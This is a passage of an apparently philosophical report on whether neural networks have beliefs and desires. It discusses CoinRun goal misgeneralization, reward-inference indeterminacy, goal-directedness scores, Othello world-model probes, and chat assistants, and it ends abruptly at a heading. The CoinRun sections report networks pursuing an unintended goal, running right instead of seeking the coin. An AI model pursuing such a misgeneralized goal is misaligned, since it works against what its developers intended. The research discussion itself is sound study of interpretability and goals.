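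*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only touching the coin earns a reward.

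In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the networks on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The networks still played competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

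In the training levels, a desire for the coin and a desire to reach the right-hand end would lead to the same moves, so someone who had watched all 100,000 levels could not have told which desire the network had. In the new levels, the two desires would lead to different moves, and the network's moves fit a desire to reach the right-hand end.

A character that runs to the right will often touch a coin by accident, so a network's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The network may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by counting how often a network would run into an invisible coin. Their networks missed the real coin somewhat less often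 than the invisible one, so they may have had a weak tendency to go for it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks went for it much more reliably in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough to train networks that could find coins anywhere.

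### Through the wall

The network might also have wanted to reach the wall, a third desire that fits the original training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The network's inner workings supported the other interpretation. The network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The training program used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest when the character was next to the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. Someone who looked for the network's desire in the critic would therefore say that the network wanted the wall. A functionalist can answer that the critic doesn't choose the moves, so its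 estimates lack the causal role of a desire.

An interpreter could still claim that the network wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the right-hand end, which would be a reasonable belief after 100,000 levels. But the character runs past coins in plain view, and an agent that wanted the coin should stop or turn back when it finds none at the end. To keep this interpretation, we would have to add that the network can't recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place and keeps expecting to find one further to the right. A desire to go right explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions.

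Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Saying that it wanted "the yellow line" would have left open whether it wanted something yellow or something line-shaped, much as the young child's use of "father" left open which concept the child had.

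These ties are not yet a problem for interpretivism, because they concern only what the networks did in training. An ideal interpreter also knows the networks' dispositions, so she could have broken the ties before anyone ran the tests. The indeterminacy objection requires a tie that even she could not break.

### Splitting a policy in two

Some ties do remain, according to a theorem in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this policy into a reward function, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

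The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short, because we can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose the coin is on the character's left, and the network can only go left or right, and it goes right. At least four combinations of beliefs and desires explain this.

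| Split | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 0 | 1 | It takes the action with the highest reward |
| Reversed planner | 0 | −1 | It takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | It goes right whatever the rewards are |
| Confused coin-seeker | 1 | 0 | It acts as if the coin were on the right |

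We can extend the first three splits to any policy, however complicated. For the perfect planner, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the network would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. For the reversed planner, we change each 1 to −1. For the indifferent planner, we set all the rewards to 0 and write the policy into the planner. The observer could watch the network forever without seeing a move that counted against any of these splits.

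These splits offset differences in desire with differences in competence, rather than in belief as the umbrella readings did, so they can disagree even more. They also imply opposite ways of helping the network. On the first split we should push the character to the right, on the second we should hold it back, and on the fourth we should bring it the coin. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which the helper falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

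### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, and the first three splits look contrived. Surprisingly, they are about as simple as a split can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They then argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a split can get the policy from it by running the planner on the reward function. So no split can be much simpler than the policy.
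2. Anyone who has the policy can produce each of the first three splits with a few more lines of code.
3. So these splits are among the simplest that fit the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible split of a human policy would be more complicated, because it needs information that the policy doesn't contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible split has to include how much of each offer came from wanting the goods, how much came from the irrelevant number, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

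They present this last step as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If people's behaviour does come from their desires and a limited ability to plan, then describing those desires and limits might be one of the shortest ways to describe the behaviour. But the sensible split would then only tie with the contrived ones and with its own reversal, in which the person has the opposite desires and is as bad at satisfying them as she seemed to be good. The reversal makes the program longer by only two minus signs, and in a programming language whose basic instruction was to minimise, the sensible split would need those signs instead. As with green and grue, we need some reason to prefer one language to the other.

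A functionalist can look inside the system for the correct split between beliefs and desires, but this may fail for a network that turns pictures directly into moves, with no separate parts for wanting and planning.

### Assuming that the agent is nearly rational

A rationality threshold rules out some of the splits. It excludes the reversed planner, which always does what it wants least. It also excludes the indifferent planner, which would do the same thing whatever it wanted and so fails List and Pettit's requirement that attitudes lead to matching action. The confused coin-seeker might pass a low threshold, but not a high one.

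Every policy has a split with a perfect planner, and a perfect planner passes any threshold for rationality. Suppose a woman puts salt in her coffee, takes a sip, pulls a face and pours it away. On this split, she wanted to do each of these things and did them all perfectly. Requiring more rationality only favours this interpretation, because on it nobody ever makes a mistake. The same difficulty arose when we redescribed the crowd's options without limit. To say that the woman wanted sugar, we have to assume something about what people are likely to want.

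Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They include assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't learn them by watching the person, because every split fits everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that we can't work out what ought to be the case from what is the case.

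Davidson could accept all this, since he treated charity as something interpreters have to assume. The theorem helps explain why they must, and why charity has to cover what people want as well as how consistent they are.

But different interpreters might make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If an ideal interpreter could have either set of standards, interpretivism implies that there is sometimes no fact about whether someone got what she wanted or made a mistake. This is tolerable in a disputed case about gambles but would not be for the woman with the salty coffee. In her case, however, no reasonable standards favour interpreting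 her as a perfect planner.

Charity gives less guidance about the CoinRun network, because we have few independent views about what such a network would sensibly want. Dennett's recipe relies partly on a system's purpose, and the people who trained the network meant it to collect coins. The recipe therefore suggests that the network wants coins, which leads to the wrong predictions when the coin moves. It would also fail for people if we took their purpose from evolution. As Langosco and colleagues point out, evolution selects for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love. Dennett can revise the ascription once he has seen the network play the new levels. The revised ascription is then based on the network's behaviour and an assumption that it is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

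### Agents and devices

Someone who raises the liberality objection will doubt that the network wants anything. "Run right and jump over obstacles" describes its behaviour fairly well without mentioning desires. Several computer scientists have started from Dennett's intentional stance and tried to measure whether this kind of doubt is justified.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description directly specifies the system's response to each input. In an "agent" description, the system pursues a specified goal, with occasional errors. They start with even odds between the two and use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to see which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

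They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach a particular balloon. The possible devices chose each move according to the last move and what was in front of the triangle.

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| It went round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
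| It went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| It took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| It moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The long route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle followed the walls, the method classed it as a device, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid them.

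The method gives sensible results for the report's earlier cases. It counts a falling stone as a device, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge", since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. They think there is strong reason to talk about goals when describing the part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of weights, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win.

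Langosco and colleagues applied the method to simulated paths on a grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the same as for a policy that found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. So a system can pursue the wrong goal and still clearly count as an agent. They did not calculate a probability for CoinRun itself, and they warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

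The CoinRun network is probably a weaker case than AlphaGo. Both have many weights, but the CoinRun network also has a short device description, "run right and jump over obstacles", that covers much of what it does. Nobody has a similarly short rule for playing go well. Still, the CoinRun network has to time its jumps differently in thousands of levels, and these movements have in common that they get the character to the right. That gives it some of the unity that Bennett requires, and more than a thermostat has.

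Much depends on which descriptions we allow. If we allow every possible device, one of them is a program that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then does it. The agent description can then be simpler than the device description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices that take a long time to compute, but point out that this could make everything look like an agent. They accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge. Dennett wanted to avoid this kind of dependence in his reply to Nozick's Martian example.

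### A score for goals

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent description with pure chance rather than with a device. Its score is how much better we predict what a system does by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side, with equal chances of either. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal is then that it will go towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. We score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened:

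```
prediction from the goal = 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50
prediction from chance   = ln(0.5)                       = −0.69
score                    = −0.50 − (−0.69)               =  0.19
```

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. The score measures how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident, so it can't show whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to stay away from it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. But that assumes systems are better than chance at getting what they want, which is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't get from the data.

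A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it gets the cheese exactly half the time, but it scores 0.69 for the goal of going left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every system whose behaviour involves no chance gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. That goal is the perfect planner's reward function again. They avoid this trivial result by measuring goals that concern the system's effects on the world rather than its own actions.

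This is of limited help, since being on the left is an effect of going left, and the mouse scores 0.69 for that too. They also mention penalising complicated goals, which works better against the worst cases. A goal that lists what to do in every situation takes about as long to state as the behaviour itself, so it gives us no reason to prefer the agent description. But being on the left, or at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, is a simple goal, so the penalty would not rule it out.

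The lectern scores zero because it can do only one thing, so assuming that it acts at random already predicts its behaviour perfectly, and no goal can improve on that. But a thermostat can score highly. If it chooses correctly ten times between heating and not heating, it scores 6.9 for the goal of keeping the room at the set temperature, ten times as much as the best possible mouse with one choice to make. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats the room only when it is already too hot, would score just as well. Orseau and colleagues apply a stricter test to thermostats, asking whether a simple rule would predict the behaviour as well as the goal does. An interpretivist who wants to answer the liberality objection needs a comparison of that kind, because most things behave more predictably than chance.

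The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. In the original CoinRun training levels, a network that always succeeded would do equally well at getting the coin and at reaching the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour when we deliberately change its environment, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They also hope to apply their measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states, which would take into account more than its behaviour.

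## A network trained on Othello moves

Researchers have made an unusually detailed study of the internal states of a network trained on the board game Othello, so we can ask directly whether the network meets an internal-representation constraint. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, which can happen to the same disc many times in a game.

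Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", and was given no board, rules or information about colours. After training, its top prediction in new games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

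Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and this copy still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time. So the network wasn't looking up whole games in a table, as Block's machine looks up conversations.

### Finding the board and changing it

As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers alone. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white, then tested the probes on positions not used in training.

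The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, then chooses the answer with the highest total. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of the squares. Probes with an extra layer of calculation had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the network layer where they did best. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time when applied to an untrained network.

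But a probe might find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the encoded board to see whether the predictions would change too:

1. They gave the network part of a game.
2. They adjusted its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, such as black instead of white on E6.
3. They let the network continue its calculation, repeating the adjustment at each later layer because information about the original board would otherwise get through.
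4. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the adjustments. The method worked just as well on another 1,000 positions that legal play can't produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned how to respond to those positions by seeing them in training.

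### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a complicated, non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding of whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right 99.6 per cent of the time, whereas linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) obtained almost the same result, with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

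The two sets of categories are related as follows:

| Whose turn it is | A "mine" disc is | A "yours" disc is |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | White |
| White's | White | Black |

A linear probe for black can't use this table, because "mine" would have to count in favour of black on one turn and against it on the next. A probe with an extra layer can combine the owner of the disc with whose turn it is, so the more powerful probes used by Li and colleagues may themselves have computed the colours. The figure of 75 per cent is also about what we should expect from a probe that detects empty squares but is right about colour only at chance, since about half the squares are occupied on average.

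Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the encoded board. They turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a fixed multiple of the probe's "mine" weights to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite the change of categories as a warning that researchers may find their own concepts in a network instead of the ones the network uses. The warning is fair, but here researchers could correct the mistake by looking further inside the network. Besides the simpler probes, Nanda and colleagues found that some of the parts that pass information forward from earlier moves attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even moves at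 each turn. This makes sense if the network tracks "mine" and "yours".

### How much the network does with the board

These experiments are promising for philosophers who think beliefs must involve inner representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello network as an example of inner states that carry information about the world. They also require such states to help cause the system's behaviour, and the interventions are evidence that the network's states do. The states can also be wrong. After an intervention on E6, the network predicts moves much like a person who misremembered the colour of that disc.

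The network also seems to use the same information for different predictions, which Block's look-up table did not do. A disc on E6 can affect whether several different moves are legal, and a single change to how the network encodes that disc alters its predictions about all of them.

Later work has both extended and challenged the claim that such networks learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello. They looked for a linear map from one model's internal states to another's instead of using probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. The mapped states were between 69 and 97 per cent similar. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

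But two networks could have similar states because both encode the list of moves, even if neither represents the board. Yuan and Søgaard compared networks trained on only 20,000 games. The two most similar networks, at 97 per cent, each predicted illegal moves about a third of the time on games of the same kind. Yuan and Søgaard also carried out no interventions, so the earlier experiments remain better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board.

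In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello would rely on the board when they learned something new. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each possible board, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at what it predicted for other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that led to the same board, and often different answers for lists that led to different boards.

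A transformer, the type of network that Li and colleagues used, scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike when it had previously been trained on Othello and 0.71 when it had not, where 1 is perfect. For distinguishing different boards, the scores were 0.62 with previous training and 0.84 without it. After training on Othello, four other types of network became better at treating the same board alike but worse at distinguishing different boards.

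The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This suggests the networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict moves.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The interventions show that a network can use an encoded board to predict moves, and Vafa and colleagues show that similar networks don't readily use the board for other things. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often encoded the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the encoded board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it probably uses both the board and at least one other method to find legal moves.

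A person who believes that there is a black disc on E6 can use that belief to find a legal move, count the discs or decide who is winning. The Othello network makes much narrower use of the board, which counts against calling its state a belief. But the test is demanding, because the network has to learn each new task from a few examples. A child who had only ever named legal moves might also need some practice before she could say who was ahead.

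An interpretivist also needs behaviour that is worth explaining by beliefs and desires, and the Othello network shows little of it. The network doesn't try to win, and we can predict almost everything it does by saying that it lists legal moves, without mentioning what it wants. Friedman and Duede add that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from mere acceptance. So the network may represent the board without believing anything about it.

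### Information is easy to find

The internal-representation constraint won't exclude much if it requires only that a system contain information that some probe can extract. A sheet of paper listing the moves of an Othello game contains everything we need to work out the board. A probe that had learned the rules could read the list and report every disc correctly, but the paper doesn't represent the position the way a player does.

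The untrained network illustrates the same point. The more powerful probes classified about 74 per cent of squares correctly from its activations, whereas always guessing "empty" would be right only about half the time. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the moves it received, and the probes could use this.

One remedy is to test how much the probe can learn by itself. In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving probes a "control task", in which the correct answers are arbitrary. For example, we could assign red, green or blue at random to each of the 60 squares on which players can move, and train a probe to report the colour of the square just played. The network can't have learned these colours, so a successful probe must have learned them itself. If a probe does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its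 success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

This makes linear probes more informative than powerful ones, because they have less capacity to learn arbitrary answers. This also fits Millhouse's proposal to judge whether a system has a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system as having it. The board is easy to read from the trained network in terms of "mine" and "yours", but working out the board from a sheet of moves requires the rules of Othello.

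Control tasks still don't show whether the network uses the information. Interventions do, and they also exclude the sheet of paper, since changing a move written on it doesn't make the paper predict anything. But even interventions can support too many attributions if we are completely free to decide which activations stand for what.

### Any algorithm in any network

Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "Ann and Tom left the shop, and Tom gave the bag to". One algorithm finds the name that appears twice and chooses the other. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers look for activations that correspond to the repeated name. They run the network on a similar sentence in which Ann gives away the bag, then copy those activations into the run on the original sentence. If they have found the right activations, the network should now answer "Tom" instead of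 "Ann". They call this an interchange intervention, and they say the network implements the algorithm if its answers change as the algorithm's would in every such test.

The relevant information may be spread over many activations, so researchers use a reversible map to convert all the activations in a layer into a new set of numbers. They make the change to the new numbers and then convert them back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be as complicated as we like, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

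The theorem is easier to understand if we think of the map as another look-up table. Each input produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, carry out the algorithm itself, and convert the result into activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect score in this way on sentences like the one about Ann and Tom, using language models with random weights, which had learned no English.

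The result raises both objections again. If we allow every map, a random network implements the algorithm for Othello, so too many things have the right inner states. The trained network also implements every rival algorithm, so nothing inside it determines which one it uses.

Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about rocks. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing slightly, so over four seconds it passes through four different states, which we can call 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, like the machine. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them). If implementing the right automaton were enough to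 have a mind, a rock would have a mind.

David Chalmers replied that this argument only requires the rock to match what the machine actually did. A real implementation must also match what the machine would have done from a different starting state or with different inputs. Chalmers realised that this isn't quite enough for a machine without inputs. A rock that contained a reliable clock and a dial with many settings could meet the condition, because the dial could record where the machine started and the clock how far it had got. He therefore required the machine's state to have several parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the machine's rules specify. A rock is very unlikely to meet this condition for any interesting program.

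Sutter and colleagues' result is more like the rock with the clock and dial than Putnam's original argument, because interchange interventions already test what a network would do in other circumstances. Their maps can mix all the activations in a layer before assigning them to the parts of an algorithm, so the parts need not correspond to separate regions of the network. Following Chalmers strictly and requiring a separate group of neurons for each part would exclude such maps, but it might also exclude the Othello network's encoding of the board, since the "mine" and "yours" directions can run across all 512 activations of a layer.

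Allowing only linear maps is a compromise, since a linear map can combine many activations but can't recognise each input separately and look up the answer. The restriction also has some justification, because what matters for a representation is that the system itself can use it, not just that an observer can find it. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a neuron can easily extract linear features, because it starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. So if a linear probe can extract a feature, the rest of the network can easily extract it too.

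Sutter and colleagues object that some networks may encode information non-linearly, and that once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to limit which ones count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with clearly non-linear encodings, but reports no known case of a pre-trained large language model encoding a causal variable this way. The Othello network seemed to use a non-linear encoding until Nanda and colleagues found a linear one by changing the categories.

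Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the categories we choose. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It encodes distance non-linearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. This is less worrying than it sounds, because we can look at how the network uses the activation. If it goes on to calculate a gravitational force, we have a reason to say that the neuron represents squared distance.

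We also don't need an exact limit on complexity to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A theory of representation can treat this as a matter of degree, as Dennett does with belief.

### Which inner description is correct?

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

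Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task by themselves. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent ways each to interpret the neurons as steps in a logical calculation. They then started from two possible algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and the search found 159 perfect matches in all.

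Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Chen et al., 2026) also reports structurally different circuits that were all small and faithful to the network's behaviour on the same task.

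These results are awkward for functionalists, who hoped that looking inside would settle ties between interpretations. They can reply that a circuit that can do a task alone may not be what does it in the intact network. Similarly, someone who can open a door with her left hand may have used her right. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider whether we need a unique explanation, since several could be equally good for predicting and controlling a network.

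Many of the differences wouldn't matter for beliefs. If two circuits both carry the information that E6 is "mine", the network represents the same thing whichever one it uses. Differences matter more when two interpretations assign different contents to the same state. There is some reason to expect fewer ties between such interpretations in networks that do more. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. Enriching Dennett's thermostat also reduced its possible interpretations, though some alternatives remained in both cases.

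The Othello network has a more basic ambiguity, because nothing in its training connected it with discs or a board. If people used a panel of 64 lamps that turned red or green according to the rules of Othello, a record of which lamps they switched on would look exactly like a record of Othello moves. A network trained on that record would end up with the same internal states, and no probe or intervention on the network could show whether those states were about discs or lamps.

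As with the thermostat and its boiler, the network's history might settle the matter. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from Othello championships, so its internal states depend partly on games that people played. The network trained on random games has no such connection, because a program generated those games without any discs. Yet it encodes the board more accurately. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of its squares, compared with 9.4 per cent for the championship network.

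## A chat assistant built on a language model

The Othello network does little except list legal moves, so an interpreter has hardly any reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude gives her much more to explain, because it answers questions on almost any subject, offers advice and helps people write programs. It runs on a language model that first learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers then used ratings of its replies, from people or other AI systems, to train the model to hold useful conversations.

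### What the assistant will say about Lu

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that if interpretivism is true, there is already evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They judge an explanation of behaviour by three criteria:

1. Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
2. Power: it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently.
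3. Tractability: its predictions are easy to work out.

An apple's "desire" to fall lacks predictive power, because we can tell when the apple has the desire only by seeing it fall. A woman's desire for coffee has more predictive power, because we can predict that she won't want another cup after several and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to work out when a friend will want coffee.

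Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to list Lu's features. It may reply that Lu is human, does research, teaches students and reads French. A full explanation of the reply would mention the training text and the model's weights, but we couldn't derive the reply from them in practice. We can easily derive much of it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has ordinary beliefs about such people. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

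If the model's further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the ascription would stop predicting them, and Lederman and Mahowald would withdraw it. If the model were that inconsistent about everything, they would deny that it had any beliefs. But they tolerate some failures, because people also shiver and make slips of the tongue, which we explain by biology. The same criteria exclude ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Someone who chatted with it for an hour might think it had beliefs, but a description of how it looks up its responses would predict its mistakes better than ascribing beliefs to it would.

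Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, reaches a similar result using Dennett's three stances. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. From the design stance, we can predict only that the program will give a suitable reply, which we could predict even if we didn't know the language of the conversation. To predict that it will say no, we have to treat it as having beliefs about what the question means.

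A sceptic can use an equally easy description, that the assistant writes whatever a helpful and well-informed person would write. This also predicts the answer about Rome and the office in Cambridge. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, prefers a description of this kind, on which the model simulates text and only appears to believe things. But to use it, we have to ask what an imaginary person with certain beliefs would say, so we are still taking the intentional stance. The sceptic can make all the interpretivist's predictions and add that the beliefs belong to the imaginary person, but an imaginary person can't produce replies. In Peacocke's example, we could attribute the marionette's beliefs to a real computer on Mars, but here the only comparable thing is the system that runs the conversation.

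### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument that doesn't start from interpretivism. Someone might compare language models to photocopiers, which pass on the meaning of what people have written without believing any of it. This view can explain how some new sentences are meaningful. A simple program that swaps names has no beliefs, yet it might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful.

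New names are harder to explain. Suppose a model invents the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre and tells a story about him under that name. Nobody used the name for him in the training text, so the model can't have copied its reference from there. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular person, and a model that only copied text, like a photocopier, would have no such intention.

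The relevant intention might instead belong to the user who asked for the story. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same request. Or perhaps the reader gives the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald object to a simple version of this view that wind might blow sand into the shape of a sentence without the shape meaning anything. A more careful version counts text as meaningful only if readers can gain knowledge from it. They reply with the example of a frog that croaks only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the frog, but it wouldn't be speaking English.

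These replies depend on judgments about meaning that a sceptic may not share. Someone who doubts that the model believes anything may also doubt that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone until a person starts using the name. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that such names provide some evidence of attitudes, which seems about right.

### Answering a question

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the same conclusion more directly in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, ChatGPT has beliefs and desires because it can answer questions and make suggestions.

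Cappelen and Dever also criticise two common arguments against this conclusion. The first is that a language model is "just" a text predictor. They reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. The second is that models make bizarre mistakes. They reply that children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

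Both replies are fair, but they don't establish the starting point. A speaking clock also answers a question when someone rings to ask the time, but we don't infer that it has beliefs. If we say that the clock answers only in a loose sense, a sceptic can say the same about ChatGPT. The obvious difference is that ChatGPT gives sensible answers to a huge range of new questions and adjusts them to what the user has already said. Interpretivists rely on this evidence, so the direct argument still seems to need something like their argument.

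### Quasi-belief

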